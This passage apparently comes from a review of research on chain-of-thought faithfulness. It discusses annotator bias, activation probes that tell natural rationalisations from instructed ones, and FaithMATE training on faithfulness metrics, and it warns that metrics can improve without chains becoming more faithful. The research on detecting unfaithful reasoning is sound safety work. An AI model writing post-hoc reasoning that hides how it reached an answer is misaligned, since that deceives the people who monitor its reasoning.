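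The argument about solvable problems is convincing, and it matches the earlier finding that models rely less on their chains when they can answer accurately without them. The argument about rationalisations is harder to accept. A large effect from removing a step suggests that the answer did depend on the steps, so the chain was not post-hoc in the usual sense. Perhaps the model had only a weak early preference that the chain could still change, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, or perhaps the annotators mislabelled these chains.

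Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, even if the model isn't rationalising. A model is less certain of its answers to hard questions, so removing a step has more effect. It also writes chains with more gaps on these questions, and annotators label those chains unfaithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues found that 38% of chains on hard logic questions were unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones. Comparing faithful and unfaithful chains on questions of equal difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

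### Whether annotators reacted to wrong answers

The annotators may have judged chains more harshly when they noticed that the answer was wrong. If so, the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness would partly come from the labelling. Language-model judges show a similar bias when they grade steps. Annotators received the question, the chain and the final answer, with instructions that correctness was not the point. The instructions don't mention an answer key, but experts can often recognize a common misconception or a wrong answer to an algebra problem without one.

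Angdembay and colleagues consider this objection plausible and offer two replies. The first is that their results barely change when they replace the four-way code, which also records correctness, with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness. This is weak evidence, because the two labels agree on 95.7% of chains and come from the same annotation process, so any bias would affect both.

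Their other reply is that the step-removal score is also reversed on the hint-induced chains, which involved no annotators. That rules out annotator bias as the only cause of the reversal. But every answer in that set is correct, so it can't show whether unfaithful chains are more common behind wrong answers. A more direct test would be to hide or alter the final answers and have new annotators label the same chains.

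### Whether artificial cases resemble the labelled ones

Angdembay and colleagues also used probes on the models' activations to compare the different sources of labels. They made a third set of chains, in which a model either solved a problem itself or was given the correct answer and told to write convincing reasoning for it. The probes could tell the two kinds of chain apart better than chance in all seven open models, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81.

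Those probes failed on the human-labelled chains. Llama's averaged 0.43 across layers on wrong answers and 0.56 on correct ones, neither reliably above chance. Probes trained on hint-induced chains did slightly better. Llama's averaged 0.62 on wrong answers, while Qwen's stayed at chance. When the hints came with logic questions instead of mathematics, only Qwen's probes transferred to the human-labelled chains, scoring about 0.55. Using only the 47 problems that Llama had failed on both extra attempts gave 0.60, close to the original figure, but with so few cases this could be chance.

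Angdembay and colleagues conclude that instructed rationalisations are a poor substitute for natural ones, and warn developers against training detectors on them. They may be right, but the failure could equally come from the human labels. In the instructed set, the model certainly had the answer before it wrote the chain. If a probe that detects this can't predict the annotators' labels, the annotators may have been labelling something else, such as gaps in the argument.

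They also trained probes directly on the human labels. On wrong answers, Llama's probe reached 0.67 and Qwen's did no better than chance. On correct answers, Qwen's reached 0.70, while Llama had only 26 unfaithful chains, too few for a reliable result. Probes trained on wrong answers didn't work on correct ones, and vice versa. "Unfaithful" may therefore cover at least two different things, although samples this small could hide a shared pattern.

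Llama's probe had almost no correlation with the judge on wrong answers (0.05), and combining the two worked slightly better than the judge alone. The activations may therefore contain information about the labels that the judge doesn't get from the text, at least for this model and judge.

### Training on one metric to improve another

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to score better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They sampled several chains per question and scored them with one metric. Then they trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters,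 on questions about elementary science (OpenBookQA) and logic (LogiQA).

Training on one of the four perturbation metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Random changes would produce about 36 improvements, so the metrics are related, but not enough to be interchangeable. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions. Higher is better in the first three columns, and zero is best in the last because a paraphrase should not affect the answer.

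| Trained on | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Dots | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Chain cut short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Mistake added | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Dots | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Cut short and dots, merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Training on dots improved the cut-short score more than training on that score itself. The two tests are closely related, since both remove text the model could have read. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrase score here, as it did in 8 of 12 cases overall. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to react to changes in its chain may also react to harmless changes. For the last row, they combined the weight changes from two trained models, which more than doubled three of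 the scores but moved the paraphrase score further from zero.

Sun, Wang and colleagues also included FUR, the method that makes a model unlearn individual steps. Training on a perturbation metric improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning score improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%). They recommend the unlearning score as the more reliable training target, but these rates are nearly equal, and the 85% excludes a run with Llama on the logic questions. Their stronger argument is that the gains from perturbation metrics varied more. Some recovered about 80% of the improvement from training on the unlearning score directly, while others recovered less than a quarter.

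Training generally didn't reduce accuracy, which rose by an average of 6% to 8% on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic questions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to rely more on their chains, but it doesn't show that the chains became more faithful. Sun, Wang and colleagues state that they measured agreement between metrics, not whether any of them is valid. Metrics can agree because they share a flaw. For instance, a model that became worse at answering without its chain would score higher on both the cut-short and the dots tests, even if the chain described its computation no better than before.
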